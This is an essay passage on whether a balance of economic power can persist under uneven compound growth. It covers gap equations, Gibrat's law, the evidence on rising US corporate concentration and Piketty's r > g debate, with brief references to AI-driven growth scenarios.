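# Is a balance of economic power stable when growth rates compound unevenly?

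## How growth differences change shares

A balance of economic power is a state in which no single actor holds most of the resources and several are strong enough to compete with the others. The actors may be firms, families or countries. In recent writing on artificial intelligence, they may also be the companies that develop AI and the economies that come to run on it. The opposite is dominance, in which one actor, or a bloc acting as one, holds the great majority of resources. Many people who value a balance do so for the sake of pluralism, the lasting existence of many independent centres of power with different aims.

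Uneven compound growth threatens any balance of economic power. An actor that keeps growing even slightly faster than everyone else eventually holds almost all economic power. It is unclear whether any actor does sustain faster growth, and what happens to those that try.

Informed people disagree widely on this, as a 2022 exchange shows. It took place in the comments on "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer", AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano's response to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. One participant argued that even small differences in how fast systems compound their power lead to gigantic differences in absolute power, because power compounds quickly compared with how fast innovations spread to other groups. Another agreed that small differences matter but doubted that anyone can keep growing faster for long. They replied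 that growth is much easier with trade, and that if both sides share the gains evenly, the rest of the world gains as much from each deal as the fast grower does. The East Asian "tiger" economies outpaced the world while they were catching up, then slowed once their incomes per head approached those of rich countries. Tesla could raise its revenue by about 50% a year for a decade because it began with a tiny fraction of all car sales.

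The trade argument is weaker than it first appears. Suppose that all growth came from trade and that trade added equal amounts to the fast grower and to the rest of the world. An actor with a tenth of the world economy would then grow nine times as fast as the rest, and an actor with a quarter would grow three times as fast. The two rates would be equal only when the actor had half of the world economy. So even on its own assumptions, the argument explains why an actor should not get from 50% to 99%, but gives no reason why it could not reach 50%. The argument also depends on the even split, because trade would leave shares unchanged if gains were proportional to size.

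### The ratio formula

Take two actors and call the difference between their growth rates, in percentage points a year, the growth differential. If the differential stays constant, then

ratio after t years = starting ratio × e^(growth differential × t)

with the differential written as a decimal, so that one point is 0.01. (This assumes continuous compounding; annual compounding changes the results slightly.) The common growth rate drops out. Two economies growing at 2% and 3% drift apart exactly as fast as two growing at 20% and 21%.

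From an even start, a one-point edge gives about 67:33 after 70 years and 99:1 after about 460. Doubling the edge halves the wait:

| Growth differential | Years from 50:50 to 67:33 | Years to 90:10 | Years to 99:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 139 | 439 | 919 |
| 1 point | 69 | 220 | 460 |
| 2 points | 35 | 110 | 230 |
| 5 points | 14 | 44 | 92 |
| 10 points | 7 | 22 | 46 |

A small difference in growth can separate a famous economic success from a famous disappointment. The economist Jason Furman, in a post quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economic growth sentences to ponder, Argentina fact of the day* (2024), put the gap between US and Argentine growth over the previous 120 years at 0.5 percentage points. Over that period, such a gap raises the ratio between two economies by 82%, enough to turn a 50:50 split into 65:35. Furman did not say whether he meant growth per head or in total.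 Output per head is the right measure of living standards, but economic power depends on total output, which also reflects population growth.

The ecologist Garrett Hardin (1960) applied the same arithmetic to competition between species in *The Competitive Exclusion Principle*. He imagined a bank with two depositors, one earning 2% compound interest and the other 2.01%. Whenever their combined funds reach two million dollars, the bank seizes one million, taking from each depositor in proportion to their balance. The seizures don't change the ratio between the accounts, so the depositor with the higher rate ends up with all the money, however small the difference in rates. Hardin called this "very strange economics but quite normal biology". The cap stands for the finite food and shelter in a habitat, and the interest rates stand for how efficiently two species produce offspring.

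The cap does affect how much money the slower depositor ends up with. Under the cap, it loses money in absolute terms until it has nothing. Without the cap, it keeps getting richer forever even as its share shrinks towards zero, which is much better for it unless the richer depositor uses its own share to take the rest.

Small growth differences also take a long time to matter. At Hardin's rates, two equal accounts need nearly 47,000 years to reach 99:1. Geological time is long enough for that, but economic history is not. Wars, inventions and changes of government will outweigh a growth advantage of a hundredth of a percentage point long before it changes shares much.

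Hardin also denied that observation could refute the exclusion principle. If two species that seem to live identically go on coexisting, ecologists conclude that they differ in some way nobody has noticed. He compared the principle to Newton's first law, under which a body keeps moving in a straight line unless a force acts on it, even though forces act on every body in the universe. The ratio formula is likewise true of any two actors whose growth differential persists, and the existence of many rival firms and countries does not contradict it. Their coexistence is evidence of forces that change growth differentials, and it is useful to measure those forces.

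### The gap equation

It helps to work with the natural logarithm of the ratio between two actors, here called the gap. A gap of 0 means equality, 0.69 means that one actor is twice the size of the other, and 4.6 means 99:1. Under the ratio formula the gap grows in a straight line, by the growth differential each year. To let the differential depend on the gap itself, write

yearly change in the gap = δ + λ × gap

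The lasting edge, δ (delta), is the part of the growth differential that does not depend on the gap. It can exist, for example, because one actor saves more or has better institutions. The term with λ (lambda) is the part that changes with the gap. A negative λ is a mean-reverting force that slows the leader or speeds up the follower more as the lead widens. Copying has this effect because a follower further behind has more to copy.

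With a lasting edge of one point (δ = 0.01) and a pull of λ = −0.02, the leader gains the full point a year when the two actors are equal. The pull cancels half of the edge at a gap of 0.25 and all of it at 0.5. The gap settles there, at shares of about 62:38, and both actors then grow at the same rate indefinitely, even though one still has better institutions. In general, the gap settles at δ divided by the strength of the pull, |λ|. The remaining distance to that level halves every ln 2 / 0.02 years, or about 35, and this half-life depends only on λ. Starting from equality, the shares are 56:44 after 35 years and 59:41 after 70.

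If λ is zero, nothing responds to the gap and the ratio formula holds without change. Any lasting edge then ends in dominance.

A positive λ means that being ahead makes an actor grow faster. With δ = 0.01 and λ = +0.02, two equal actors reach 99:1 in about 116 years instead of 460. A large enough head start can also outweigh a lasting growth edge. If the follower has the one-point lasting edge and λ stays at +0.02, the leader still pulls away if it begins with more than about 62% of the total. Superexponential growth, in which an economy's percentage growth rate rises as the economy gets larger, produces a positive λ. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* uses it to argue that a leading country could come to produce over 99% of global output. Tobias Sytsma's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, finds the same divide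 between fading and compounding leads in a model that tracks several gaps at once.

The resting gap is the edge divided by the pull, so acceleration widens it only if the edge grows by a larger factor than the pull. A commenter under *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* on the forum LessWrong argued that leaks, spying and the ordinary spread of technology happen at human pace, so if AI made one country's progress a hundred times faster, catch-up by others would not accelerate to match. In the example above, that would raise δ from 0.01 to 1 and leave λ at −0.02. The resting gap would rise from 0.5 to 50, which is a ratio with 22 digits, and one country would dominate. If copying also became a hundred times faster, the gap would still come to rest at 62:38, with a half-life of about four months instead of 35 years. The two participants in the 2022 exchange can be read as disagreeing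 about the ratio of the edge to the pull.

A constant λ is a simplification. The pull may well weaken when the gap is large, if a follower can no longer understand or afford what the leader does. In that case a balance can survive small disturbances for centuries and then fail after a big one.

### When the edge changes every year

Actual growth differences vary from year to year. Suppose that no actor has a lasting edge and that the difference is random and independent each year, with an average of zero and a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of five percentage points.

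With λ at zero, good and bad years do not cancel out. The gap follows a random walk, and its typical size grows with the square root of time, reaching about 0.5 after 100 years and 1 after 400. A lasting five-point edge produces a 99:1 split in 92 years, while random edges of the same size take more than 8,000 years to make a gap of that order typical. But the gap can grow without limit, so at a sufficiently late date one of the two actors almost certainly holds nearly everything, even though neither was ever better at growing. Random growth among firms raises the same problem for market concentration.

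Hardin described an experiment that resembles this. For more than a decade, Thomas Park and his collaborators kept two species of flour beetle together in closed containers. One species always died out, but under some conditions the survivor varied, however carefully the team controlled the surroundings. Hardin thought the result was hard to interpret, but it is what we would expect if chance separates two close competitors and nothing helps the one that falls behind.

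With a pull of λ = −0.02, the gap no longer spreads out indefinitely as it does in a random walk. It varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.25, so the larger actor's share is below 56% about two thirds of the time, and the lead changes occasionally.

Random variation also makes a pull of this strength hard to detect. Over ten years, the pull would shrink a gap of 0.5 by about 0.09, while chance alone would typically move the gap by 0.16 in either direction. A decade of data on two actors is too little to distinguish a weak pull from none, and fifty years is barely enough.

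### Three kinds of reversion

People who say that leaders "revert to the mean" may mean any of three processes, which affect a balance of economic power differently.

Growth rates can converge without restoring the original shares. If a firm initially outgrows its rival by five percentage points a year and that advantage halves every ten years, the gap between their log sizes eventually widens by a total of 0.72. A market that began at 50:50 ends up near 67:33 and stays there, because equal growth rates keep the gap constant.

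Sizes can revert when λ is negative, meaning that the follower outgrows the leader because it is behind, or the leader slows because it is ahead. With no lasting edge, the gap of 0.72 would halve every 35 years and shrink towards zero. A lasting edge would stop the decline at the resting gap.

A slowdown alone does not show which of these is at work. Both examples in the 2022 reply are fast growers that slowed down. The tigers had grown fast because they were behind, so catching up both closed much of the gap and slowed their growth. Tesla slowed because it was running out of market to take, which does not particularly help its rivals win that market back. Telling the two cases apart requires looking at what happens to the gap after the fast growth ends.

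The remaining possibility is a stationary distribution, in which the spread of sizes across a whole population of actors keeps its shape while individual actors move about within it. For example, a country's ten largest firms might hold a fifth of all sales in every decade, even though most of those firms change from one decade to the next. Turnover is the replacement of the actors at the top, whether or not the top's share changes. Random growth alone will not produce a stationary distribution, because it spreads sizes ever further apart. Something must limit the spread, either a force that pulls sizes back together or a steady replacement of old actors by new ones, as when firms fail and others enter, or when heirs divide a fortune.

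### What a balance needs

A balance can last only if relative sizes tend to revert after they diverge, or if replacement has the same effect. Reverting growth rates can preserve the balance for a while if each growth advantage fades before it adds much to the gap. But new advantages keep arising, and if nothing closes the gaps left by earlier ones, the total gap follows another random walk.

The pull must also be strong enough to limit the effect of differences in growth. With two actors, one nearly always holds more than half, so the test is whether the smaller can resist the larger. Nobody has established the largest ratio at which it can, so two to one serves here as an illustration. If one actor has a lasting growth edge of one percentage point, the pull must have a half-life of no more than 48 years to keep the ratio within that limit. With a five-point edge, the half-life must be under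 ten years.

A faster-growing actor takes longer to reach half of the total when it has more rivals, but the time increases much more slowly than the number of rivals. If ten actors start equal and one grows one percentage point a year faster than each of the others, it takes 220 years to hold half of the total. With a hundred actors, it takes 460 years.

Turnover among the leading countries is neither necessary nor sufficient for a balance of economic power. The same five countries could keep a balance for centuries by holding steady shares of the world's output. If instead one country after another held 95% of output for a generation, there would be turnover but never a balance. Turnover does affect what a leading country can expect, and one that is likely to lose its position has some reason to want rules that protect countries that have lost theirs.

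Pluralism requires more than a balance of power. Two equal blocs can check each other while each suppresses every independent centre of power within its borders. Conversely, many independent centres can survive under a dominant actor, but only as long as it chooses to tolerate them. Concentration can also increase without any difference in growth rates, because actors can combine. If six of ten equal powers begin to act as one, their bloc immediately holds 60% of resources.

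## Firms: Gibrat's law and corporate concentration

Firms offer some of the best evidence on uneven growth, because there are millions of them and government offices have recorded their sizes for about a century. In 1931 the French engineer Robert Gibrat claimed that a firm's size neither raises nor lowers its expected percentage growth. Economists usually start from this claim, known as Gibrat's law, which means that λ is zero in the gap equation.

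### How luck alone concentrates an industry

Steindl, in the encyclopedia entry *Size Distributions in Economics*, sets out the derivation. Each year, chance multiplies a firm's size by some random factor, so its size after t years is its starting size times t such factors. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

log size after t years = log starting size + ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₜ

Each ε (epsilon) is one year's random growth, with the same average, m, and the same variance, σ² (the square of the standard deviation), for every firm in every year. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent random numbers approximately follows a bell curve. The logarithm of a firm's size after t years therefore approximately follows a bell curve with average m × t and variance σ² × t. Economists call the resulting distribution of sizes lognormal. It has many small firms and a few very large ones, as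 most real industries do, but the variance of the logarithm grows in proportion to time, without limit.

Suppose that 100 equally good firms start at the same size and that yearly growth has a standard deviation of 20%. After 50 years, the standard deviation of log size is 0.2 × √50, or 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the middle, so the luckiest firm is e^(1.41 × 2.5), or about 34 times, as large as the median firm. The average firm is about 2.7 times as large as the median, so all 100 firms together are about 270 times as large. The luckiest firm therefore has roughly an eighth of the total, up from a hundredth at the start, and the ten largest together hold about half. After 200 years, the largest firm alone would typically hold about two fifths.

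The Polish economist Michał Kalecki objected in 1945 that the variance cannot keep growing like this, because real size distributions are fairly stable. Steindl recounts that Kalecki therefore assumed larger firms have worse chances of growth, which amounts to a negative λ. With λ = −0.02 and the same 20% shocks, the negative λ removes about 4% of the variance each year while the shocks add 0.04, so the two balance when the variance is 1. The largest of the 100 firms then typically holds 7% or 8% of the total, and that share has no tendency to rise.

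### Stability without a pull on leaders

Herbert Simon showed in 1955 that a steady supply of new firms is enough to keep the spread of firm sizes stable, even if large firms grow as fast as small ones. In his model, each new unit of business (a customer, say) goes to a newly founded firm with some small probability, and otherwise to an existing firm with a probability proportional to its size. Every existing firm has the same expected percentage growth, so Gibrat's law holds, but the distribution still settles into a fixed shape with a Pareto tail, in which the share of firms above a given size falls as a power of that size. A lower exponent means more inequality at the top, with the largest firms holding more of the business.

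Steindl explains the power law using cities, but the argument works equally well for firms. If the number of firms grows at rate n a year, the fraction of firms older than t years is e^(−n × t). If each firm starts at size 1 and grows at rate g a year, the firms larger than x are those older than ln x / g. Substituting this age for t shows that the fraction of firms larger than x is x^(−n/g). Faster entry raises n/g and therefore makes the top of the distribution less unequal, even if incumbents grow as fast as before.

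A minimum size has a similar effect. As Toda (2017), in *Zipf's Law*, explains, Xavier Gabaix showed in 1999 that random growth produces a Pareto tail if units that shrink to some floor cannot shrink further. The exponent is then

exponent = 1 / (1 − minimum size / average size)

so a floor at 9% of the average size gives an exponent of 1.1. Erzo Luttmer's 2007 model has firms that enter and exit, with each entrant paying a cost to draw its starting position at random from the existing firms. There the exponent approaches one as the cost of entry rises.

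In these models, the exponent depends heavily on how often firms exit. In one that Toda reviews, firms have no average growth and face 20% yearly shocks. They exit at a constant rate, and new firms of a standard size replace them. If 2% exit each year, the exponent is about 1.6. If 0.2% do, it is about 1.1. All of these models produce a stationary distribution.

An exponent of exactly one is called Zipf's law, under which the second-largest firm is half the size of the largest, the third-largest is one third the size of the largest, and so on. Toda estimated an exponent of 1.097 for the 5.7 million US firms in 2011, with size measured by number of employees, and found values slightly above one in every year from 1992.

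The value of one is also a dividing line for economic power. If sizes followed the power law exactly from the largest firm to the smallest, the largest firm would have these shares of the total:

| Exponent | Largest of 100 firms | Largest of 5.7 million firms |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 9% | 0.2% |
| 1.1 | 16% | 3% |
| 1.0 | 19% | 6% |
| 0.8 | 30% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 61% |

When the Pareto exponent of firm sizes is above one, the largest firm's share of the economy shrinks as the number of firms grows. The number of firms hardly matters when the exponent is well below one, because the top few firms have nearly everything. A single company could dominate an economy with millions of firms only if the exponent were far below any value that Toda found.

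### Do large firms grow faster?

Santarelli, Klomp and Thurik, in *Gibrat's Law*, surveyed about 60 studies of the law and concluded that it is neither generally valid nor systematically wrong. Much of the conflict between the studies' results comes from which firms they include.

Edwin Mansfield tested Gibrat's law in 1962 with data on almost all firms in the US steel, oil-refining and tyre industries. He examined ten cases, each covering one industry over about ten years between 1916 and 1957. When he counted firms that closed as having shrunk by 100%, the law failed in seven cases. Among surviving firms alone, it failed in four cases when he compared the growth of different size classes, and in three when he used a regression. Among firms above the minimum efficient size for their industry, the regressions were consistent with the law in all ten cases, but in six of them growth varied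 significantly less among the largest firms than among the smallest.

Later US studies found that small surviving firms grow faster than large ones. David Evans (1987) followed 42,339 manufacturing firms from 1976 to 1980 and found that growth fell with size in 89 of 100 industries, though the departures from Gibrat's law were largest among small firms. Bronwyn Hall (1987) also found slower growth among larger firms in a study of 1,778 publicly traded US manufacturers between 1972 and 1983. *Gibrat's Legacy* (Sutton 1997) reviewed this research, and Santarelli and colleagues list Sutton among three influential surveyors who concluded that the evidence does not support the law.

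The finding that small firms grow faster partly reflects which firms survive, because small firms close more often and those that stay open are disproportionately the ones that grew. Santarelli and colleagues describe a Spanish study of 1,971 manufacturers in the early 1990s. Small firms that survived grew faster, but small firms also failed more often, and expected growth including failures had no significant relationship to size.

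Age explains much of the remaining relationship between size and growth. In *Who Creates Jobs?*, Haltiwanger, Jarmin and Miranda (2010) used census records of US businesses and found no systematic relationship between size and growth among firms of the same age. Small firms seem to grow quickly because many of them are young. A 2011 summary by the NBER, the research organisation that published the paper, described young firms as facing an "up or out" environment, in which they either expand or close. Being small does not in itself make a firm grow faster, so this is weak evidence that smaller firms tend to catch up with larger ones.

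British data even show a period in which large firms grew faster than small ones. *Size and The Growth of Firms* (Samuels, 1965) found that Gibrat's law had held until the early 1950s, when large firms began to grow significantly faster. *The Size and Growth of Firms* (Singh and Whittington, 1975) confirmed this for 1,955 listed companies that survived from 1948 to 1960. Companies with assets below £250,000 grew by 6.1% a year on average, and those with more than £4 million grew by 8.4%.

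Singh and Whittington also regressed the logarithm of each company's final size on the logarithm of its initial size. Gibrat's law predicts a coefficient of one. They found 1.06, so the typical gap between two companies widened by 6% over twelve years. That corresponds to a λ of about +0.005, at which a gap doubles in about 140 years. They warned that the coefficient may be somewhat too high because large companies were more likely to have revalued their assets, though this did not affect the comparison of growth rates by size class.

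The advantage does not seem to have lasted. *Growth and size of firms* (Hart and Oulton, 1996) examined 87,000 independent UK companies and found that smaller ones grew faster only among companies with about eight employees or fewer. Above that size, there was essentially no relationship between size and growth. Studies of the world's largest industrial firms in the 1960s and 1970s are similarly inconclusive. The larger firms showed a weak tendency to grow more slowly, but this seems to have reversed between 1972 and 1977.

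Large firms matter most for a balance of economic power, and their λ appears to be close to zero, sometimes slightly positive and sometimes slightly negative. Kalecki's pull may exist for small firms, but nobody has shown that it reliably restrains large ones.

Large firms grow more steadily than small ones, which slows concentration and violates the full version of Gibrat's law. Gabaix, in *Power Laws in Economics and Finance*, separates this version, under which the whole distribution of growth rates is the same at every size, from a weaker one about average growth. In Singh and Whittington's data, the standard deviation of twelve-year average growth was 6.6 points for the smallest companies and 4.9 for the largest. If yearly shocks were independent, those figures would correspond to yearly standard deviations of about 23% and 17%, close to the 20% in the example of 100 firms. Singh and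 Whittington attributed the difference to diversification, since a large company can offset a bad year in one market with a good year in another. But the variation fell less with size than it would have if large companies were collections of independent small ones.

### A century of rising concentration

If the size distribution of firms were stationary, the largest firms' share would stay roughly constant, but in the United States it has risen for a century. For *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*, Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2024) digitised tax statistics on American corporations from 1918 to 2018. Between 1931 and 2018, the share of corporate assets held by the top 1% of corporations rose from 70% to 97%, and the top 0.1%'s share rose from 47% to 88%. The top 1% by sales increased their share of sales from 60% to 80% between 1959 and 2018.

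The timing differed by industry. Concentration rose mainly before the 1970s in manufacturing and mining, and mainly after them in services and trade:

| Share of assets held by the top 1% of corporations | 1930s | 1950s | 1970s | 1990s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All industries | 72% | 74% | 85% | 93% | 97% |
| Manufacturing | 67% | 70% | 85% | 91% | 95% |
| Services | 46% | 46% | 57% | 80% | 87% |
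| Retail and wholesale trade | 49% | 44% | 54% | 74% | 86% |
| Agriculture | 33% | 36% | 31% | 41% | 47% |

The top 1% includes thousands of companies, so these percentages don't show that a few firms dominate. The United States had 463,000 corporations in 1930 and 5.8 million in 2010, so the top 1% grew from about 4,600 companies to about 58,000. Even the top 0.1% contained about 5,800 companies in 2010. Kwon and colleagues checked that the rise was not simply a result of counting more tiny firms. The top 1% also gained on the rest of the top 10%, and the 100 largest manufacturers increased their share of manufacturing assets from around 20% in 1909 to over 50% in the 1970s. But they note that the trends tend to be weaker in studies of a few giants, such as the 20 largest companies in the whole economy.

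The same figures give a rough estimate of the Pareto exponent. In a Pareto tail, the top 0.1%'s share divided by the top 1%'s share equals 0.1^(1 − 1/exponent). The ratio was 0.67 in 1931 and 0.91 in 2018, which gives exponents of about 1.21 and 1.04. The top of the distribution has become much more unequal and moved most of the way to Zipf's law, where the exponent is 1.

Concentration has also risen outside the United States. *Business Concentration around the World* (Ma, Zhang and Zimmermann, 2026) uses official statistics from ten other market economies. In the countries with sales data, the top 1% of firms typically had around 50% of sales in the 1950s and about 80% in the 2010s. By contrast, the largest 1% of firms by number of employees accounted for roughly half of all jobs throughout the twentieth century.

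Much of the earlier debate concerned the years since 1980. In 2020 David Autor and four co-authors used US census data to show that the largest firms were taking a growing share of output in many industries. They argued that markets increasingly rewarded the most productive "superstar" firms, and that the growth of these firms also reduced labour's share of income because they spend relatively little of their revenue on wages. The longer record does not refute that argument, but it shows that explanations based only on recent technology or policy leave out most of the rise in concentration.

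Tax statistics cannot show how often the leading companies change, because they group firms by size without identifying them. Random growth alone would produce some turnover. Under Zipf's law, the largest firm starts at twice the size of the second. If both have independent yearly shocks of 17%, the second has about an 18% chance of being ahead after ten years and a 30% chance after thirty, and other firms may overtake the leader too. History loosely fits this pattern. U.S. Steel was the largest American company at the start of the twentieth century but lost that position long ago. Apple, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Nvidia are now among the most valuable, and all date from 1975 or later. American business has therefore become more concentrated even with substantial turnover among its largest firms.

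### Concentration that rises towards a limit

Standard growth models usually assume a stationary distribution of firm sizes, so they have trouble explaining a century of rising concentration. *Economic Growth and the Rise of Large Firms* (Chen, *Econometrica*, July 2026) offers a model in which concentration rises as a normal part of growth and Gibrat's law holds throughout.

Chen first shows that richer economies have more unequal firm sizes at the top. Across 33 OECD countries between 2008 and 2017, the Pareto exponent fell as income per head rose within each country. The estimated slope implies that doubling income per head lowers the exponent by about 0.05. The US exponent also fell steadily between 1978 and 2019. For the top 1% of US firms, Chen cites an estimate by Cao and co-authors that the exponent fell from 1.17 in 1995 to 0.99 in 2014. All these figures measure firm size by employment,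 so they are hard to reconcile with the flat employment share that Ma and colleagues report, although Chen's US data cover only the last part of their period.

In the model, firms grow by learning from more productive firms. Each firm has chance meetings at a certain rate and adopts the productivity of the firm it meets. The important assumption is that a firm only meets firms more productive than itself. In a Pareto distribution with exponent k, the firms above any given level are on average k/(k − 1) times as productive as that level. The expected percentage gain from a meeting is therefore the same for small and large firms, and so is their expected growth rate.

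Copying narrows a gap in economic power only if the follower learns more from it than the leader does. In earlier models by Lucas and Moll and by Perla and Tonetti, firms meet others at random, so a leader rarely meets anyone worth copying and grows more slowly. In Chen's model, leaders learn as much as followers do, and random meetings keep widening the gaps between firms. Chen supports the assumption of equal learning with a survey of firms' technology use by Cirera and co-authors, who found that backward firms rarely jump straight to the most advanced methods and that larger firms are more likely to adopt them.

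Concentration in the model still has a limit. A firm that is twice as large needs twice as many researchers to have the same chance of a meeting. As the exponent approaches one, the total size of all firms grows without bound, so a fixed number of researchers provides fewer meetings per firm. The distance between the exponent and one shrinks at a constant percentage rate and never reaches zero. More researchers would move the economy toward Zipf's law faster, but not past it. This limit depends on the assumption that the number of researchers a firm needs rises in proportion to its size. If large firms needed fewer researchers relative to their size, they would grow faster than small ones, and the argument for a limit at one would no longer hold.

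Chen reports that US output per head closely tracks k/(k − 1), as the model predicts, and that the logarithm of k − 1 falls in a nearly straight line. The match is encouraging, but many quantities in a growing economy trend smoothly over four decades, so it does not establish that learning from larger firms caused the concentration. The model also assumes infinitely many firms, none of which is big enough to matter individually. It can explain why large firms as a group gain on small ones, but it cannot be used to predict whether one of them might take over.

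### Why no firm took over

Random growth concentrates an economy slowly when there are many firms. If 5.7 million firms started at the same size and their yearly growth varied randomly with a standard deviation of 20%, the largest would typically have less than 0.1% of their combined size after a century and around 6% after four centuries. Few firms last four centuries, and a firm would need a persistent advantage to reach that share much sooner.

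Some firms do have persistent advantages. Knudsen, Levinthal and Winter (2017), in *Systematic Differences and Random Rates*, ask why these do not lead to persistently faster growth. In their model, several firms sell the same product, and each knows that selling more will lower the price. A firm's best level of output is proportional to (price − its unit cost) / price. If the price is 0.50, the best output for a firm with a unit cost of 0.30 is twice that of a firm with a unit cost of 0.40. The lower-cost firm grows faster until it reaches that size, then stops because further expansion would reduce its profits. It stays larger, but from then on only random changes in costs alter the firms' relative sizes, and growth looks much as Gibrat described.

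That protects a balance within one market if costs are not too unequal. In the simulations, about 27 to 31 firms remained after 1,000 periods when costs never changed, but only about five remained when costs had large random changes and adjustment was instant. The model also has a single market with fixed demand, whereas a real company that has filled one market can enter another, as Amazon did when it moved from books to general retail and then to cloud computing. Kwon and colleagues point out that this can make individual markets less concentrated, because the newcomer competes with local leaders, while the economy as a whole becomes more concentrated.

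Economists have long expected management itself to limit a firm's growth. Adam Smith thought that in large companies, which salaried managers run with other people's money, "negligence and profusion" must always prevail. In the traditional theory of the firm, as Singh and Whittington describe it, unit costs fall as a firm expands, reach a minimum and then rise. Large firms near that minimum should therefore grow more slowly than small ones. Another school held that managers care more about growth than profit, and that a firm has no maximum size but can expand only at a limited rate in any year.

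The growth data favour the second view, at least over the range of sizes economists have observed. If companies became unmanageable as they grew, the largest should consistently grow more slowly than the rest, and they don't. Ma and colleagues suggest that better corporate governance and corporate law partly explain why large companies have prevailed despite Smith's prediction. However, no company has tried to run most of a large market economy, so management could still become a severe limit at sizes far beyond today's.

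New firms are probably a stronger constraint. They take customers and workers that incumbents would otherwise have, and a few eventually become leaders. The number of US corporations grew more than twelvefold between 1930 and 2010. The top 1% still gained share, but it also came to include many more firms as the total grew. According to Ma and colleagues, the 1,000 largest American companies now have about half of all company revenue, an average of about 0.05% each.

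Antitrust law limits firms in a more targeted way. It can break up a company, as US courts did with Standard Oil in 1911, or stop competitors from merging. Steindl notes that the size distribution of firms usually changes slowly, but that a big wave of mergers can change it abruptly. Ma and colleagues stress, however, that antitrust aims to prevent anti-competitive behaviour, which is different from limiting size. For example, a small rental company can have a near-monopoly in one neighbourhood, while a huge retailer can face fierce competition everywhere.

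Concentration rose by similar amounts in countries with different laws, so antitrust has evidently not prevented large firms from gaining share from small ones. It may still have prevented the few large firms in an industry from combining into one. Statistics on the top 1% of firms cannot show whether it did, because such a merger would barely change them.

The supply of workers also limits firms' growth, and it is the limit that automation affects most directly. In Toda's model, firms compete for a fixed number of workers, so they cannot all keep expanding. The average growth of existing firms therefore stays close to zero, which keeps the exponent near one. Wealth has no such limit in the model, and Toda argues that this is why it follows a different power law. The evidence from Ma and colleagues suggests that large firms have avoided the limit, because they have increased their share of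 sales for decades without increasing their share of employees.

Ma and colleagues think automation may be responsible. Automating a task often has an upfront cost, which a large firm can spread over more output, so when machinery gets cheaper, large firms automate first. They then expand by adding capital instead of workers. Consistent with this, sales became more concentrated in manufacturing, where capital per worker has risen a great deal, but employment did not. Capital per worker has risen much less in retail and wholesale trade, and there employment concentration rose almost as much as sales concentration.

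Whether AI will favour large firms, as earlier automation did, depends on how much of its cost is fixed. If a company must reorganise its work, prepare its data and hire specialists before AI is of much use, most of the cost is fixed and large firms have the advantage. If a small firm can rent the same AI as a large one at the same price per task, and needs little preparation to use it, AI could instead let small firms do work that previously required a large staff. The evidence on past automation supports the first possibility, but most of it comes from machinery that firms had to buy and install.

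## Private wealth: the debate over r and g

A firm may stop growing once it has filled its market, but its owners can put their profits into other companies, land or government bonds. Some of the limits on firms' growth therefore don't apply to private fortunes. The best-known argument that private wealth will become more concentrated comes from the French economist Thomas Piketty, whose book *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013, English translation 2014) compares r, the rate of return on wealth, with g, the growth rate of the economy.

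### What Piketty argued

When r is above g and owners reinvest enough of their returns, inherited wealth grows faster than output and wages. Piketty thinks this helps to explain why wealth was so concentrated in almost every society before the First World War. Around 1910, the richest 1% owned 60% or more of all wealth in Britain and France. Two world wars, the Depression and progressive taxation followed, and the share is now 25–30%. Piketty thinks slower population growth and competition between countries to attract capital might widen the gap between r and g again, but he considers the outcome uncertain.

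The book was less clear about whether concentration would rise for ever. Greg Mankiw, a Harvard economist and critic of the book, quotes its phrase "endless inegalitarian spiral" in a reply. *The Rise and Decline of General Laws of Capitalism* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2015) quotes another passage, in which wealth tends towards a long-run equilibrium that is more unequal when r − g is larger. In *About Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, Piketty (2015) chose the second reading, writing that inequality "will converge toward a finite level". He added that he did not view r > g as "the only or even the primary tool" for explaining the twentieth century or forecasting the twenty-first, because political shocks and institutions had mattered so much.

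He also pointed out that r > g is harmless by itself. If every family owned the same amount and r were 5% and g 1%, each family's wealth could keep pace with the economy if it reinvested a fifth of its returns and spent the rest. When r exceeds g, owners' wealth can grow faster than the economy, but whether it does depends on how much of their returns they reinvest.

### The arithmetic of one fortune

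A fortune's share of the economy changes each year by roughly

r − taxes − consumption − division among heirs − g

with each term in percentage points. Suppose that r is 5% and g is 2%. Taxes take a fifth of the return, or one point, and the family spends another 1% of the fortune each year. Each heir has two children, with 35 years between generations, so division halves each person's inheritance every 35 years and costs about two points a year.

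| Deductions included | Yearly change in share | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | +3% | Doubles in 23 years |
| Taxes | +2% | Doubles in 35 years |
| Taxes and consumption | +1% | Doubles in 69 years |
| Taxes, consumption and division | −1% | Halves in 69 years |

In the last row, each heir's share shrinks even though r is three points above g. This is the main reason Mankiw (2015), in *Yes, r > g. So What?*, was not persuaded by the prediction of a spiral. With these deductions, r would have to exceed g by more than four points for an heir's share to grow.

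Division among heirs is the easiest deduction to avoid. If heirs marry people as rich as themselves and each couple has two children, each child inherits the equivalent of one undivided fortune. Heirs can also leave the money in a single trust. Each heir then has a claim on a smaller part of it, but the trust's share still grows by 1% a year, and a trust that invests and votes its stock as a block is a single actor in a balance of economic power.

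The consumption of very rich people is also hard to interpret. Arguing against a consumption tax, Piketty notes that food and clothes are a tiny part of what they spend, and that most of their spending buys "influence, prestige and power". A large political donation, for example, reduces the donor's fortune but may increase the donor's power.

None of these deductions grows with the size of the fortune. In the gap equation they reduce the lasting edge, δ, but leave λ at zero, so they can stop a family from gaining but don't slow families more the further ahead they are. A tax that rises with wealth would have that effect. Piketty's rule of thumb is to set it by the difference in growth rates. If top fortunes grow by 6–7% a year and average wealth by 1–2%, stabilising concentration might take a tax of 5% a year or more on the top fortunes. If larger fortunes earn higher returns, however, families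 could gain faster the further ahead they are.

### Jones's formula for top wealth

In *Pareto and Piketty*, Jones (2014) uses a simple model to explain how wealth can settle into a stationary distribution even when every living person's fortune grows faster than average wealth.

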